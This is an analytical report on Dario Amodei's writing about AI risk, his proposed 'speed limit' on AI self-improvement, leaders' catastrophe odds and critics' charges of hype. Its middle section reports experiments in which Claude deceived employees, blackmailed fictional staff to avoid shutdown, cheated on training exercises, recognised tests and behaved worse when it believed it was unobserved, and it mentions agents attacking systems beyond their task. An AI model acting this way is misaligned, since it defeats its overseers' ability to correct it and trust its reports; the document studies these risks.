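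In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Instead he proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. (Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.)

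The wait would give evaluators time with each new model before it started work on the next. It would do much less to slow the loop, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Even a delay three times as long would be only about half a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. To gain that much time, the government agency in Amodei's proposal would have to use its power to lengthen the wait substantially.

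## The 2026 essay on risks, and the odds the leaders give

Most of the dangers behind Amodei's call for a speed limit already appear in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published on 26 January 2026. The essay runs to 38 pages, according to Axios, which received an advance copy. Amodei asks what could go wrong on the way to the good future he described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and proposes defences against each danger. The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

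Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies are more surprising because most of them are modest. Amodei thinks AI could kill millions of people or end political freedom, yet he mostly asks for disclosure laws, export controls and better safety research.

### Three rules

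Amodei begins with three rules for discussing AI risk. One is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and any quasi-religious way of thinking about the subject. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using the language of religion and science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says a backlash followed, and that by 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving political decisions more than the risks, even though real danger had come considerably closer.

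He also wants writers to admit uncertainty. He says AI may not advance nearly as fast as he expects, some of the dangers may never appear, and he may have missed others.

The remaining rule is to intervene as "surgically" as possible. Companies can adopt safeguards voluntarily, but he thinks governments will have to make some rules too. Laws can destroy economic value, coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right, or backfire, so he wants them to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary. He sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but only if there is stronger evidence of an imminent, concrete danger.

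This approach suits a company that would have to obey any strict law, which is a reason to check it against the risks Amodei describes. It works well for dangers that grow gradually and visibly but badly for those that stay hidden until it is too late, and he thinks some AI dangers may be like that.

### Fifty million geniuses

The rest of the essay follows from the thought experiment about a national security adviser and 50 million geniuses. Amodei has them appear as a literal country in about 2027, and thinks the adviser should worry about five things:

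1. Autonomy risks. The country may have hostile aims of its own.
2. Misuse for destruction. If it does whatever anyone tells it, like a country of mercenaries, terrorists could hire it.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a company could control the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could put people out of work, as in his warning about office jobs, and concentrate wealth in very few hands.
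5. Indirect effects. The world may change too fast for people to cope.

He thinks a competent adviser would call this the most serious threat to national security in a century, and possibly ever.

The thought experiment makes a vague danger easy to picture, but it also makes the danger seem more sudden than it is likely to be. Powerful AI would follow a series of weaker models, and governments and companies could learn from each of them. The comparison with people may also mislead, because people have ambitions before anyone gives them orders and an AI system may not. Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect, since the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien" in their motives.

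### Would AI turn against people?

Amodei thinks the country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. To act in the physical world, it could take control of robots and self-driving cars, design better ones, or pay people to act for it. The question is therefore how likely it would be to choose this, and he rejects two confident answers to it.

Amodei thinks AI could turn against people. He says developers have already seen models deceive, flatter, blackmail and cheat. He thinks training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that many things can go wrong in the process. Others say this could never happen because developers train models to do what people ask. They compare AI to a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody fears will commit murder because the impulse has nowhere to come from. Amodei believes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI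 researcher, holds this view.

Others say that AI will inevitably seek power. Their argument, which is at least 20 years old, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different settings.
2. Gaining power helps with almost any goal.
3. Training therefore teaches the model to seek power, either for its own sake or as a step in every plan it makes.
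4. Once the model is capable enough, it applies the lesson to the real world, and disempowers or destroys humanity along the way.

Amodei thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such neat arguments turn out to be wrong.

### Characters instead of a single goal

Amodei's most specific objection to the power-seeking argument is that models are psychologically complex. The argument assumes that a model has one narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it. He says Anthropic's research suggests that a model instead picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", during pre-training, from the human writing it learns to predict. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task,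 so the model doesn't have to work out its methods purely from the goal.

Amodei argues that theory alone doesn't show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, but he doesn't conclude that it is safe to ignore. A model might learn from science fiction that machines rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating the other players. It might have a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person, or enjoy power for its own sake, as some people do. In a footnote, he says the weaknesses of the simple theory should make us less worried about power-seeking in particular and more worried about behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

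This is a good argument against certainty of doom, but it offers little reassurance. People are psychologically complex too, and Amodei himself mentions that a few have come close to conquering the world. His evidence also comes from models well short of powerful AI. He expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, and developers are extending reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to more kinds of work. Later models could therefore be more single-minded than the ones Anthropic has studied, which matters a great deal to critics who are more worried than he is.

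### The evidence from tests

Most of Amodei's examples of misbehaviour come from Anthropic's own experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined employees who gave it instructions. In another, they told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

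In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on exercises in which cheating was possible. After it cheated, Claude apparently decided that it was a "bad person" and became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the researchers understand the exercises. Cheating no longer broke a rule, so Claude could still see itself as good. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view of models. If Claude had simply wanted to win, permission to cheat shouldn't have improved its behaviour elsewhere.

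Critics say that such experiments entrap the model by leading it to behave badly. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only in retrospect, and that the cheating experiment used exercises Anthropic actually trains its models on. His answer is fair for the cheating experiment, but the blackmail scenario was staged, so it shows only that a model can behave this way, not how often one would. The Hugging Face incident later that year provided evidence from real computers, when OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their task.

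Another objection is that many AI systems could keep each other in check, as people and countries do. Amodei replies that companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may all fail together. Suppose five systems each have a 10 percent chance of going wrong. The chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they fail only because of a flaw they all share.

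He also does not trust tests before release to catch every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of them. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it.

### How he would guard against it

Anthropic's first defence is the constitution, the written principles on which it trains Claude. The version published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains values and describes the character Claude should have. This approach follows from the theory of personas, because if training selects a character, developers should describe a good one in detail. Amodei thought Anthropic could realistically train Claude by the end of 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of the document. That might still not be enough, since a model that handles ten million tasks a day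 and goes badly wrong in one out of a million would do so ten times a day.

He also puts hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers can now identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude, which are patterns that correspond to ideas people can understand, and can trace some of the steps in its reasoning. Anthropic uses these methods to look for signs of deception before it releases a model. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding the part that will break next month. Interpretability could expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, though he doesn't claim it can do so reliably yet.

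The other defences are monitoring models in use, publishing any problems, and legislation. Anthropic releases a report on each new model, often hundreds of pages long, but Amodei thinks the least careful companies could endanger everyone even if the best behave perfectly. He therefore wants laws that begin by requiring transparency, with stricter ones to follow if the evidence becomes stronger. Anthropic supported two transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

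His preference for limited intervention suits this danger least. He believes that some flaws may become evident only when it is too late and that a model may hide its aims from its testers, and a company can't disclose flaws it doesn't know about. The legal speed limit he later proposed is a much stronger rule, and it doesn't depend on anyone first catching a model misbehaving.

### Individuals with the means of mass destruction

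Even if AI does exactly what its users want, Amodei worries that some of them could use it to kill on a huge scale. That takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two rarely go together. Somebody with the training to make a biological weapon usually has a good career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the American biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, and killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but failed to make biological weapons. By giving everyone expert help, AI could provide the ability to people who have only the motive.

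A simple formula shows why this matters. The number of people able and willing to attack is

$$A = N \times m \times a$$

where $N$ is the population, $m$ is the share who want to kill on this scale, and $a$ is the share of those people who are able to. Take a billion people and suppose that one in ten million has the motive, which makes 100 people. If one in a thousand of them has the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI raises that to one in twenty, the number is five, although nobody has become more malicious. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

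Amodei recalls that in 2023 sceptics said language models offered nothing that a search engine didn't. By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The resulting likelihood still depends on how likely success was to begin with, since tripling a chance of one in a thousand gives three in a thousand. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a general science degree through the whole process.

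He thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that the people who might use this help may never try. An attack would take months of patient work, could easily infect the attacker, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change, some terrorists are very patient, and an attack only has to happen once. Over a few years, he sees a serious risk of an attack that could kill millions.

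Claude's constitution forbids any help with biological weapons. Users sometimes find ways around a model's training, so Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. On some models these cost nearly 5 percent of what it spends on answering users. A rival could save that money by dropping its own classifiers, so Amodei doubts that voluntary safeguards will last and thinks the time for a targeted law may be close. He also wants companies that make genetic material to order to screen what customers ask for, which no federal rule requires. Faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection would help too, but he expects less of them, because a disease spreads by itself and a response takes organisation.

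Amodei gives cyberattacks much less space in the essay, although AI has already carried them out on a large scale, including for state espionage. He thinks they are much less likely to kill people, and that defenders have some hope of keeping up.

### Governments and companies that seize power

Amodei worries more about the powerful than about lone attackers. Today's dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. A government with powerful AI might no longer need them. He describes four tools:

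- Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat any army, or follow every citizen.
- AI surveillance could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.
- AI propaganda, from an assistant that has known someone for years, could persuade most people of almost anything.
- An AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use all of this.

Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state. His next concerns are, in order, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward when he runs one. They lack the powers of a state, but he thinks they could use their products to brainwash their users.

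The evidence for the surveillance is real, since China already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. The evidence for the drones is partial, because Ukraine and Russia fight with drones but most of them are not fully autonomous. The claim about propaganda is much more speculative. Amodei extrapolates it from people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots, but harm to vulnerable users is weak evidence that AI could convert a population.

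Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter a would-be conqueror with powerful AI, because the AI might find ways to locate submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. A country could also take over another through surveillance and propaganda, with no obvious moment for a nuclear response. Even if several powers with equally good AI held each other back, each could still oppress its own people.

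The most important defence he proposes is to stop selling China chips, chip-making tools and data centres. He also wants democracies to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He thinks this rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he suggests new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He sees legitimate uses for autonomous weapons and strategic planning, but asks for extreme care with them and for rules that prevent a handful of people from controlling a drone army. He would eventually like the world to treat the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

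But arming democracies strengthens the second group on his own list. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and notes that legal safeguards are already eroding in some of them. His principle is clear about propaganda but vague about weapons, where governments will be most tempted to bend it. Anthropic also supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and export controls handicap its Chinese competitors. None of this makes his argument wrong, but outsiders can't rely on his neutrality when they judge it.

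### Indirect effects

The last category covers problems that could arise even if the others don't. Very fast progress in biology might let people raise their own intelligence, but the attempt could make them unstable or hungry for power. AI might also change daily life for the worse through products that people use willingly. Amodei imagines an AI inventing a new religion, or widespread addiction to AI companions. He also imagines people letting an AI tell them what to do and say all day, and living well but without freedom or pride. He still thinks people can find purpose without creating much economic value, if society stops tying self-worth to it.

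He cites little evidence here beyond early reports of chatbots harming users, and calls the list illustrative. His proposed defence against these problems is equally thin. He hopes trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent them, which assumes developers have already dealt with autonomy risk.

### When the remedies conflict

Amodei admits that reducing one danger can increase another. Developers need time to make AI safe, but a democracy that slows down could fall behind an autocracy. A government that overreacts to the threat of biological terrorism could build the surveillance state he fears. Unemployment could leave people too angry to deal sensibly with the other dangers.

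In January he proposed, as a compromise, denying autocracies chips for a few years and letting democratic countries spend part of the resulting lead on building AI more carefully. He called this a "slight moderation", and said that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking for an extra year or two. Most of his reasoning about China hadn't changed, so he seems to have shifted mainly because he now thought the danger was much closer.

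### The odds they give

The essay contains no overall probability of catastrophe, but Amodei has given one elsewhere. In September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked him on stage for his "p(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but the question in its social media post, which TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reproduces, was about the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar took his answer to include badly misused AI and threats to social systems as well as extinction.

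Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a second figure, a 10–25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, without a date. Amodei might have become more or less pessimistic between the two statements, or he might have quoted the top of his range on stage.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more precise estimate in September 2026, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company who had just resigned to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon wrote that executives soften their language for the press but express fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.

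| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, undated | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" (Axios' words) | None |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

Hubinger's number is lower than Amodei's 25 percent, but Hubinger may well be the more worried of the two. He estimated only the chance of extinction, which is one of the ways things could go really badly, and only over ten years. His figure of more than 10 percent over a decade is more than about 1 percent a year. Amodei's figure can't be converted to a yearly rate because he gave no deadline.

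Outsiders' estimates are just as hard to compare, because some of them mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of AI, has put the chance of human extinction at 10–20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 percent, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent. LeCun says that any number is a wild guess, but that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

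The estimates also combine two judgements, how likely powerful AI is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving, as Amodei did for the next ten years, and puts the overall chance that it causes a catastrophe at 25 percent. That person thinks powerful AI has a 28 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who agrees about the danger but gives powerful AI only a 20 percent chance of arriving would put the overall risk at about 6 percent.

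The odds a leader gives also depend on what they expect people to do about the danger. In the essay, Amodei writes that the odds are good "if we act decisively and carefully". He didn't say on stage whether he was assuming such action when he gave his 25 percent figure. If he was, the risk without it is higher, but if he was assuming that nothing changes, good policy could lower the risk.

All this makes it hard to take at face value his statement that the essay isn't meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood." He could fairly say that he meant each danger separately. Four independent dangers with a 7 percent chance each give about a 25 percent chance that at least one happens, so he can consider each one unlikely and still be very worried. But four months before the essay, he told an audience that the chance of a very bad outcome was one in four. Readers who see only the essay don't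 learn that, and they need some idea of the odds to judge whether disclosure laws and export controls are anywhere near enough.

Waiting won't settle who was right, either. Amodei put the chance of a good outcome at 75 percent. If everything went well, the result would favour someone who had put it at 99 percent over Amodei, but only by odds of about 1.3 to 1. It would count much more heavily against Yampolskiy, who gave a good outcome one chance in ten thousand.

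## The case that the forecasts are hype or fear-mongering

Several prominent people in the AI industry reject Amodei's forecasts, and some doubt that he believes them himself. They claim, often in the same interview, that Anthropic's leaders are wrong about the technology, that their forecasts serve the company, and that their warnings hurt the people who hear them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on whether it is honest or makes money for the company.

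### Wrong about the technology

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he argues that they struggle with basic logic, don't understand the physical world, can't retain information for long and can't plan anything complex. He thinks they are reliable only on topics their training data covers. At Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, his team worked on "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. One of these, V-JEPA, learned intuitive physics from videos and did much better at it than language models such as Gemini and Qwen, with far less training data.

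Some of this has aged badly, since Claude Opus 4.5 finished half of its four-hour programming tasks, which it couldn't have done without some planning. LeCun could reply that programmers have published so much code that the training data covers most of what they do. The physics result is harder to dismiss, but Amodei's forecasts don't depend on it much, because he defines powerful AI mainly by what a person can do through a computer. Language models could fall well short of human intelligence and still take over a lot of office work, since jobs like accounting rarely require predicting how objects will move.

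LeCun rejects the job forecast too. Capacity reported that he called the prediction of 20 percent job losses "ridiculously stupid", arguing that current systems come nowhere near replacing most white-collar work. In April 2026 he wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). He told people to listen to economists on this subject, not to Altman, Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio or himself. Despite this advice, he gave his own view a few weeks later, telling Axios that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier revolutions.

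Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has attacked the idea that developers can reach AGI just by making models bigger. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long considered unlikely to succeed, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Pure scaling had not produced AGI by then, but Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was still a year away. Developers had also begun to add reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the failure of pure scaling is weak evidence about their current methods.

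Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, groups Amodei and Clark with people whose confident AI forecasts failed. Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and nine years later Marcus knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced. Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis within about a year. Marcus writes that Amodei "promised" AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner as early as 2026, but Amodei had written "could". Marcus also chose these examples because they failed. They show that eminent people can be badly wrong about AI, but not how often. A fair count would also have to include the sceptics' failed predictions.

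His more recent argument is about money. He says in Ma (2026), *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, that the race to build computing power will eventually hit a wall. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, could end up with high costs, fierce competition and thin margins, as airlines have. AI could still be extremely useful, as air travel is. This would undermine Amodei's forecast only if the money ran out before powerful AI arrived, a risk that Amodei accepts.

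Another objection, which would hold even if language models became as good as Amodei expects, comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They don't think AI is a fad, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from the spread of those products through society, and say each happens at its own pace. In a talk, Narayanan used language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps with it as early adoption. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They also think that benchmarks and exam scores are poor guides to economic effects, since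 a model can, for instance, pass a bar exam without being able to run a case.

The two sides therefore make opposite predictions about the day powerful AI arrives. Amodei says everyone in Washington would know it. Narayanan and Kapoor say no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, according to the paper outline quoted in *AI as Normal Technology*.

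Adoption can be fast. By Anthropic's own figures, its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. But much of the early demand was for help with programming, where a customer can test the result in minutes and nobody needs a licence. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong objection to Amodei's hopes for medicine, which depend on hospitals and regulators. It is a much weaker objection to his warning about AI research, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as training finishes.

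### Forecasts that serve the company

Some critics care less about whether the forecasts are right than about who profits from them. When Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Quartz granted that his argument might be sincere but called the essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying out loud. Amodei had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" that makes restraint difficult. Quartz replied that he was in the trap himself, "collecting revenue". It also called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. The timing proves little, since software companies release small updates constantly. But Anthropic does have a financial motive, because its $1.5 trillion valuation depends on investors believing that AI will become far more powerful.

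The best-known version of the charge is about regulation. In October 2025 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark says that people who look closely at AI find "true creatures". He also compares AI to a hammer factory where one day a hammer announces that it is a hammer, and says he is "deeply afraid".

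His evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown more signs of recognising its situation than earlier models, and that AI was beginning to write parts of the tools that train its successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

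On 14 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), the post intensified a frustration that had been building for months. California had just passed SB 53, the transparency law, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it.

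Clark's remark in his speech that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" helps Sacks's case, because a suspicious reader could take it as a plan. But Clark's proposals were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs and mental health and to publish details about misaligned systems.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported a state law only because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups would help everyone, and that AI products should carry labels as food and medicine do. He also thought openness now might prevent the kind of harsh reaction that he believed had held back nuclear power. Reid Hoffman,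 the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied formally in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption that keeps smaller companies out of SB 53. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as did nearly every Republican senator when the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

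Amodei clearly answers the charge about start-ups. He doesn't fully answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a law can also give a company an advantage over rivals of its own size. Anthropic already published its safety policies, so a rule requiring other large companies to do the same added little to its own work. Still, a company with a "sophisticated" strategy would gain very little from a law that only requires large companies to publish documents. In 2024 Amodei also had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that a company intent on burdening its rivals should have welcomed.

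The charge has more force against Anthropic's proposals of June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this to aircraft certification. Testing has a fixed cost. If it came to $20 million a model, it would take 0.04 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, but 4 percent for one earning $500 million. The threshold would also cover a young company that had raised enough to train a large model but had almost no sales. However, the government could block Claude as easily as any rival's model, and Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism.

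Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks Amodei wants control of the industry. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, he said Amodei believes that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Huang said that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open, not "in a dark room".

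An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Amodei was angrier on a podcast the next month. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that he called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He also resented the label "doomer". His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 percent within three or four years, and he said this had taught him how urgent the benefits of AI are. Nvidia then accused him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". Amodei considers open source a red herring, because people can't read a language model's inner workings even when they can download it.

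Huang's summary is a caricature, and no quotation from Amodei supports it. Nvidia also sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so it gains from having more builders, and Amodei wants to stop it from selling chips to China. But Amodei hasn't fully answered the point about the dark room. Outsiders who can download a model can study it in ways that Anthropic doesn't allow with Claude, even if they can't read it like ordinary software.

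In a post covered by The Decoder, LeCun wrote that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'". He concluded that Amodei was either dishonest or suffered from a "huge superiority complex", believing that only he was enlightened enough to have such a tool. The journalist Derek Thompson raised the objection more politely in an interview with Clark on Thompson's website. He asked why private companies should build AI when they can't build nuclear weapons and Anthropic has compared the two. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories.

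LeCun leaves out the possibility that Amodei sincerely believes others will build powerful AI whatever he does, and that it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders. That position is coherent but also very convenient, since any company competing to build powerful AI can use it to justify continuing, and it gives no guidance on how fast Anthropic itself should go.

### The bomb and the shelter

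In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model from the public and gave it to a group of large companies so that they could repair their systems first. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes the OpenAI chief's summary of Anthropic's message: "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head." In Altman's analogy, Anthropic would then sell its chosen customers a bomb shelter for $100 million. He thought fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI in the hands of a few "trustworthy people".

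Anthropic gave the participating companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, $100 million in free use of Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security work, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. This doesn't refute Altman, because free credits are a common way to win customers and cost the seller less than their list price. But giving them away is a much worse business than selling the $100 million shelter he described.

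Anthropic's later conduct also fits both readings. It soon released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the public version, Fable 5, is the same model except that it doesn't respond to requests about security, biology or chemistry, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Both models cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship. A company that took the danger seriously would limit the public version in this way, but so would a company that wanted to profit from selling a safe version of a model that had frightened the industry for two months.

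LeCun dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion" (Ziyauddin, 2026). Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that he was responding to Aisle, an AI security company, which claimed that smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of Anthropic's analysis. How much this proves depends on whether those models had to find the flaws themselves, since confirming a flaw is far easier once its location has been published. If Aisle is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special Mythos was, but the danger is greater, because anyone could do the same with a cheap model.

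### Warnings that do harm

Huang made a different complaint in May 2026, in an interview described by Ma (2026) in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*. He said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean well but may frighten young people away from work that the country needs. If they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and America then needed more of them than ever, "that's hurtful". He called it ridiculous to say that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs, and he blamed chief executives who acquire a "God complex" and suddenly think they know everything. He named nobody, but the forecast about entry-level jobs is Amodei's.

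Huang supported this by distinguishing the task of a job from its purpose. An engineer's task is to write code, but the purpose is to solve problems. He also thinks demand for code is far from its limit, and that the world needs a trillion lines a day rather than the fixed billion that pessimists assume. This is the Jevons argument again. Even on his figures, the number of engineers would stay the same if each one wrote a thousand times as much code. Huang also estimates that AI has created more than half a million jobs in a few years. Even if all of these were in the United States, they would be about 0.3 percent of the US labour force.

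LeCun worries about younger people. In *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026), he says a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and even cause human extinction. He wants them to go to college and study what they enjoy. He also says chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

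The evidence for this harm is thin so far. Angelo notes that there is no research on how the warnings affect high school students. A Gallup poll found that 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about the development of AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier, but the poll can't separate the effect of Amodei's warnings from the effects of layoffs or AI itself. ZipRecruiter, a job site, found that new graduates were considering starting their own businesses, gig work or the trades instead of full-time jobs. Huang fears this kind of change in plans, though many of the graduates may never act on it.

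Even solid proof of harm wouldn't show that the warnings are mistaken, since a true diagnosis can also make a patient miserable. What matters is whether the warning does more good than harm overall. Suppose that preparing early brings a benefit $B$ if the danger is real, and that a false alarm does harm $C$ if it isn't. If $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, a warning is worth giving when

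$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

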